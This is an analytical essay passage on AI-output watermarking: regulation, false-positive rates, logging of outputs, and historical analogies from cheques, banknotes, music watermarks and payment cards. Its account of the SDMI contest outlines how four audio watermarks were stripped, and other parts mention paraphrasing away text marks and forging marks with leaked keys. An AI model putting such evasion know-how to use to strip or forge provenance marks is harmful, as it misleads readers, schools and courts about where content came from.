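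None of these rules creates a checkpoint that every item must pass through. The code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata and to offer detectors inside the services where people see content. A company's marks might therefore go unread even if it complies fully.

The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. Companies that still don't mark those systems' output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The later deadline for interoperability still stands, as Paul, Weiss explains in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*.

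The deadline didn't make the text detectors public. Anthropic says its own is still in private preview, though it plans to expand access. Two months earlier, Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, had complained that companies were meeting the law's promise of clear information with detectors most people couldn't use, which she calls "Machine-Only Transparency". In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026), Google's head of EU government affairs warns of nearly the opposite problem, that too many overlapping labels could make it harder for people to get clear context.

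A bank loses money on each forged cheque it pays, so it has a reason to improve its forgery detection a little whenever losses rise. An AI company risks a fine if its system as a whole is inadequate, but it loses nothing when one essay goes undetected. The website that showed the essay isn't liable under the marking rule.

California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, is narrower. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. Companies must put a hidden disclosure in the output and offer the public a free detector. They face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

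A California amendment goes further than the EU code by requiring large platforms, from January 2027, to check what people post for standard provenance data and show users when it is there. This is the closest either law comes to the paying bank's inspection. But unlike a bank, which can refuse a cheque, a platform only has to report the data it finds, and files without any still go through.

### Ten thousand false flags

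At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that tests a million human texts will wrongly flag 10,000 of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), OpenAI was concerned that the error rate of text watermarks, though low for a single text, was a problem across large volumes.

How serious this is depends on how many of the tested texts are marked. Suppose somebody tests a million human texts and 100,000 marked passages of 200 tokens each, and the detector finds 80% of the marked ones. It will flag 90,000 texts, 11% of them human. With only 10,000 marked passages, it will flag 18,000 texts, more than half of them human.

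The company can set a stricter threshold, but the detector will then miss more marked text. The top row of the table uses OpenAI's detection rates for psychology passages. The other rows are estimates based on the earlier assumption that scores vary by about one unit between passages.

| False-positive rate | False flags per million human texts | Marked 200-token passages found | Marked 400-token passages found |
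|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 53% | about 81% |
| 3 in 100,000 | about 30 | about 20% | about 49% |

Mistral's tests found over 90% of marks at the 0.1% rate, which suggests that other methods may lose less. Longer texts also help. For 2,000-word student essays, a company could set a very strict threshold and still find most unedited marks.

Making detectors work together could make the problem worse. If a checker sends each text to ten companies' detectors, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about 9.6% of human texts will be flagged at least once, or about 96,000 in a million. To bring the total back to 10,000, each company would have to lower its false-flag rate to about 0.1%, and its detector would miss more watermarks. A signpost in the text that directs the checker to a single detector would avoid this, if short pieces of plain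 text can carry one reliably.

Repeated tests of one person have the same effect. At a 1% false positive rate, a student who writes 20 essays without AI has about an 18% chance that the detector flags at least one.

Positive pay produces false alarms too, but the bank then asks the firm, which knows whether it wrote the cheque and has every reason to answer truthfully. When an essay is flagged, there is no equally reliable person to ask. The student knows who wrote it, but honest and dishonest students alike will say that they did. Drafts and editing histories can help, though many honest writers don't keep them.

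A correct flag can also lead to an unfair accusation. OpenAI worried in 2024 that its detector might unfairly affect non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* concluded that watermarks would mostly help identify the output of popular models and be of limited use where the stakes are high. These error rates support that conclusion, at least for short texts.

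### Logging as a digital positive pay

A company that logs what its models write can look up whether a text is on its list, much as a cheque's drawer can check their records when the bank calls. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest that direct logging may suit text, while fingerprints, condensed descriptions that software can search quickly, may suit pictures and sound because they can still match after some alteration.

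The simplest text log stores a hash of each answer, but changing a comma would defeat it. A better one stores short runs of words. A 300-word answer contains 293 overlapping runs of eight words. If somebody replaces a quarter of the words at random, about 29 of those runs survive. Several may be common phrases, but 29 matches with one logged answer would be hard to explain as coincidence. OpenAI's watermark detector found only 17% of passages after a similar edit, so a log could be much better at detecting text with scattered changes.

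A full paraphrase leaves hardly any eight-word runs intact. The company could search by meaning instead, which should catch some paraphrases. But thousands of people ask for summaries of the same novel, so a summary written by a person will resemble many of the logged ones, and the false flags will return.

| Text | Watermark detector | Log of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A long answer, copied unchanged | Usually finds the mark | Finds it |
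| A 50-token reply | Usually misses it | Finds it, but may also match human texts by chance |
| An answer with a quarter of its words replaced | Usually misses it | Probably finds it |
| An answer that another model has paraphrased | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| A summary from which somebody deleted the word "no" | Finds the mark but not the change | Finds the summary and shows the change |
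| Human writing with a forged watermark | Wrongly reports a mark | Finds no such answer |
| A student's essay that the model proofread | May find a mark | Finds it, and can't tell who wrote it |

The log may be most useful for checking the detector's results. If the detector had wrongly flagged 10,000 human texts, the company could look them up in the log, find no match for nearly all of them, and withdraw the accusations. It would have to keep the log for long enough, though. The check might also clear a dishonest student whose light paraphrase kept the watermark but few of the original runs of words.

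The proofread essay is a harder case. The code requires a company that logs to keep only the outputs, so it has no copy of the draft the student pasted in. Keeping the prompts as well would show who wrote what, but would intrude much more on privacy. Even the outputs are sensitive, because an answer about a drug's side effects or a letter to a divorce lawyer reveals a good deal about the person who asked for it. Positive pay intrudes less, since the bank would learn the number, payee and amount from the cheque anyway.

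A missing entry also means different things in the two lists. A cheque missing from a firm's positive pay list is suspect, but a text missing from one AI company's log may have been written by a person, by another company's model, or by a model running on somebody's laptop.

The log also lacks the kind of support from users that cheque lists have. A firm sends its bank a list of cheques because the list protects the firm's money. Someone who plans to pass off AI writing as his own would rather the company kept no log, and the code requires companies that keep logs to let users control what goes into them and how long it stays there.

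## Can one history of forgery predict another?

A forecast about AI watermarks based only on cheques rests on one case. The cheque's safeguards don't count as separate cases, because they all protected the same document from the same forgers, and the same hurried tellers checked them. Banknotes, music recordings and payment cards provide three more cases, but they don't all support the same forecast.

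### Same result or same cause

Suppose two shops on a street close in the same year. If both closed because their landlord doubled the rent, the owner of a third shop with the same landlord has reason to worry. If one closed because of the rent and the other because its owner retired, the closures had different causes, so the third owner learns very little from them.

The philosopher Paul Bartha turned this difference into a test for analogies, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *By Parallel Reasoning*. The known case must have a "prior association", a connection between some of its features and the outcome. It must also have "potential for generalization", meaning that no important difference prevents the same connection from holding in the new case. "Forgers beat the cheque's safeguards, so they will beat AI marks" gives an outcome without a cause. "Forgers beat scrollwork because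 cameras could copy fine lines cheaply" includes a cause, but one that clearly doesn't apply to a digital signature.

An analogy can be useful without passing the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to generate ideas from using them to justify conclusions. Thefts of blank cheques are a good reason to ask who might steal a signing key, but we can't use them to predict how often keys will be stolen.

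Forecasters sometimes predict how long something will last from how long similar things have lasted, without arguing about causes. The prediction depends on which things they count as similar. An AI watermark resembles a banknote's security features in one way and a hidden signal in a song in another, and those two groups have very different records. Philosophers call the choice between such groups the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish the difficulty of estimating one individual probability from that of making many such predictions at once. The future of AI watermarks is a single case, so we can't settle it by counting. The best we can do is prefer past cases whose outcomes had causes that also apply to AI.

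### The one-pound note

In 1797 a French attack set off a run on the banks, and the British government stopped them from exchanging notes for gold. The Bank of England issued £1 and £2 notes to make up for the missing coins. *Inimitable notes* (Adam, 2023) explains that most people had little idea what a banknote should look like, because the Bank's smallest note had been £5, worth over £500 today.

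The Bank made things worse by printing from worn plates that its engravers had recut. According to David Jury's *Printing the inimitable*, genuine notes varied more than forgeries, and Bank officials recognised the real ones by accidental scratches in the engraving. The number of forged notes detected each year rose from 3,000 in 1803 to 31,000 in 1817.

The Bank responded mainly by prosecuting people, more than 2,000 of them according to British History Online. More than 300 people were hanged between 1797 and 1821, according to the Bank's page *Counterfeit and imitation notes*. Adam, a curator at the Bank, writes instead that courts had sentenced more than 300 people to death by 1817. The number hanged is uncertain partly because of how the Bank kept its records. *Managing the Gallows* (2007) found that the Bank compiled thorough statistics on its prosecutions but avoided recording who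 was executed.

It is hard to tell how much a better paper watermark helped. British Notes' *The Search for the Inimitable Note* reports that an Act of Parliament gave the Bank a monopoly on paper with a waved-line watermark from 1801. If that date is right, detected forgeries rose tenfold after the watermark arrived. Adam instead dates the new watermark to after the design competition that began in the late 1810s, and says it was too complex and costly for most counterfeiters to attempt. That would mean it arrived at about the time the Bank stopped issuing small notes, so we can't separate the effects of the two changes.

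A government inquiry in 1819 received 180 proposals for preventing forgery. The Bank tested new designs by asking its own engravers to copy them. It gave up on the last serious candidate, a note in five colours with a mirror image on the back, when its engraver produced a good copy in September 1821. This test of durability was so strict that the Bank rejected every new design and went on issuing notes that were much easier to forge.

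An 1850 account on Dickens Journals Online defends the decision, arguing that even a poor imitation of an elaborate note could fool someone who didn't know what to look for. Experts made mistakes too. The account describes a Bank inspector whose evidence had helped condemn thirteen people in Wales. The next morning he declared a genuine note a forgery, and all thirteen received a reprieve because of his mistake.

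The wave of forgery ended when the Bank withdrew the small notes in 1821 and gold coins replaced them. Over the next nine years, courts convicted fewer than 100 people of offences involving Bank of England notes. The Bank achieved this by no longer giving paper money to the people least able to check it, rather than by adding a better security feature or a record check.

Counterfeits are much rarer among modern notes. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* reports that fewer than one note in 24,390 was counterfeit in 2025. The Bank removed about 200,000 fakes with a face value of £4 million, when £90 billion of genuine notes was in circulation. In 1817, forgeries came to over £37,000 against an issue of about £28 million, a share by value roughly 30 times as high. Counterfeit euro notes were rarer still in 2025, at 14 per million genuine notes, according to the Banque de France's *Number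 of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). British progress hasn't been steady, though. Only 99,000 fakes were detected in 2024, the lowest figure in more than 30 years, according to Bira (2026), a retailers' association.

These low rates reflect the sorting system and the public's incentive to check notes, as well as the design of the notes. The public finds only a minority of the fakes. Machines find most of them when the cash industry sorts notes for reuse, often after a fake has been spent only once. Anyone left holding a counterfeit loses its full value, which is a good reason to look at it. The rates therefore don't by themselves show that a security feature can work without a record check at each payment.

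### Four watermarks in three weeks

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music-industry companies, wanted audio players to block pirated songs. Players would identify a protected song by its hidden watermark, and damage to the watermark would show that somebody had compressed the file, as people did before sharing music online. In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to attack four such watermarks over about three weeks.

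Craver, McGregor and colleagues describe the contest in *Reading Between the Lines*. For each watermark, entrants received a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a second song, also marked, but no explanation of how the mark worked. They had to make the second song's mark undetectable without spoiling the sound. They could submit attempts to an online detector to find out whether they had succeeded.

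The researchers compared the two versions of the first song and found the differences.

- One watermark added very short echoes, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 fiftieths of a second. They removed it by measuring how the mark had changed the first song and reversing that change in the second.
- Another cut narrow notches in the sound at certain frequencies, and the researchers filled them in.
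- A third added bursts of sound near 1,350 hertz. Shifting the music by about a quarter-tone was enough to hide them from the detector.
- They beat the fourth by slightly stretching and squeezing time, never by more than 0.6 milliseconds.

The online detectors accepted all four attacks. There was some dispute about whether the altered music still sounded good enough. The attacks on the third watermark passed a listening test that SDMI held afterwards, and the researchers were confident that they could refine the others.

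This is the closest of the three cases to an AI watermark, because software checks a hidden signal and the attacker wants to remove it. But the entrants could compare marked and unmarked copies, which an attacker can't do with AI text. Image watermarks are more vulnerable, because someone who asks an AI tool for a trivial edit to their own photograph may end up with nearly identical images with and without the mark. Google and OpenAI also already let the public test images for a mark.

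The contest also shows only what experts could do. It doesn't tell us how many ordinary listeners would have bothered.

### From stripe to chip

A magnetic stripe gives a shop the same data at every payment, so a criminal who reads it once can write it onto a blank card. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a new code for each payment, which the bank can check. Recording one code doesn't help a criminal make the next payment.

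Britain's chip and PIN system officially began on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*. The 2004 figures come from APACS, then the industry's trade body, as reported in Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK* and The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005). The later figures come from UK Finance.

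| Losses on UK cards | 2004 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7m | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Lost and stolen cards | £114.4m | £96.3m | £109.8m |
| Purchases without the card | £150.8m | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| All card fraud | £504m | £618.1m | £594.9m |

Counterfeit card losses fell by 96%, and UK Finance credits the chip. The remaining fakes copy the magnetic stripe, and criminals typically use them in countries that haven't finished switching to chips. This is the best example in the four histories of a safeguard that stopped the crime it was designed to stop.

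Some of the fraud moved elsewhere. Soon after the change, *UK card fraud on the rise* reported that fraud abroad on British cards had increased by 126% in a year, as criminals used the cards in countries where shops didn't check chips. The rise in online and telephone fraud is less clear evidence of this move. It had already grown by 24% in 2004, before chips could have caused criminals to switch to it, and APACS said it was growing in line with remote shopping.

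The criminals also did not make up everything they had lost. Total losses in 2025 were only 18% higher than in 2004, much less than the rise in prices, and losses per pound spent fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025. Banks also added one-time passcodes to online purchases. Criminals now trick customers into revealing the codes, but the average loss per remote purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025.

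### How fast can the defender change?

Physical safeguards spread slowly. The Bank of England introduced printed cheque forms about four decades before any other bank did. Banknotes change faster, but replacing the old ones takes years. The Bank of England (2026) reports that 150 million paper £20 notes were still outstanding in March 2026, six years after the polymer version came out. By contrast, an AI company can change its detector key overnight.

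However, the new key protects only new text. Text already published keeps its old mark, so the detector has to check every key the company has used. If the company changed its key every month for five years, an undated text would need 60 tests. With a 1% false-positive rate for each key, the detector would wrongly flag about 45% of human-written texts. Bringing the total back to 1% would require a rate of about one in 6,000 for each test, which raises the necessary z score from 2.33 to about 3.6. A passage would have to be about 2.4 times as long to reach that score. Changing keys often therefore makes watermarks in short texts harder to detect, although it also makes the pattern harder for forgers to learn.

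A leaked key causes a different problem, because even if the company stops using it immediately, a forger can still mark a new text with it and claim that the model wrote it last year. The Bank of England faced a similar problem when Nazi Germany forged its notes during the Second World War, and it withdrew every note above £5. But an AI company can't recall what its users have published. If it stops trusting the old key and hasn't kept a log, it disowns genuine work along with the fakes, as Nikon did.

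Cheques avoid most of this because British banks usually refuse one that is more than about six months old, so next year's copying tools are little threat to this year's cheques. Banknotes can last much longer. The Bank of England paid a £10 note of 1800 after 127 years in circulation, but it could examine the note first. By contrast, someone can save a watermarked picture today and remove the watermark in private with the tools of 2036.

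How much that matters depends on what the picture is for. A fake photograph of a candidate does most of its damage before the election, so whoever made it gains very little by stripping the mark ten years later. The danger is greater for archives and courts, which may have to judge an old file when no other marked copy survives.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Cheques | Banknotes | Music watermarks | Cards |
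|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers beat at least one safeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the stripe |
| They beat all of them | Nearly | Well enough to pass some fakes | Yes, all four | No, the chip has held up well |
| They used an easier route where one existed | Yes | Yes, the small notes | The rules left little choice | Yes |
| Each use involves a record check | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| The holder benefits from the mark | Usually | Yes | No | Yes |

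Only the first pattern clearly holds in all four cases, and it supports a fairly weak prediction, that attackers will beat some AI marks, which they have already done. The chip is evidence against the stronger claim that somebody will defeat any single mark. Signed provenance records rely on a hidden key, as the chip does, so counterfeit signatures should stay rare. An unsigned picture is rather like a purchase made without the card, because the safeguard is intact but nobody can test it.

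Attackers look for an easier route nearly as consistently. The music contest hardly tested this, though Craver and colleagues noticed that a real pirate could have done something the contest didn't allow, which was to repair the damaged part of a mark instead of removing the whole mark. For AI, the easier route is to use a generator that adds no mark. The card figures suggest that pushing people towards such generators can still be worthwhile, because some people who lose one method don't take up another.

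The use of record checks doesn't distinguish the marking systems that succeeded from those that failed. Banknotes do well without a check at each payment. If "checking" means looking up every item, this counts against the claim that marking can last only as part of a checking system. But machines regularly sort banknotes and remove the fakes, and published text goes through no comparable process unless social networks scan what people upload.

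The last row gives the most plausible shared cause. People who hold a genuine banknote or card want its security features to work, but listeners with pirated songs wanted the watermark gone, as do people hiding their use of AI. The music contest is therefore a better guide to AI watermarks than cheque forgery is, though it is only one contest, and the watermarks in it were designed more than 25 years ago.
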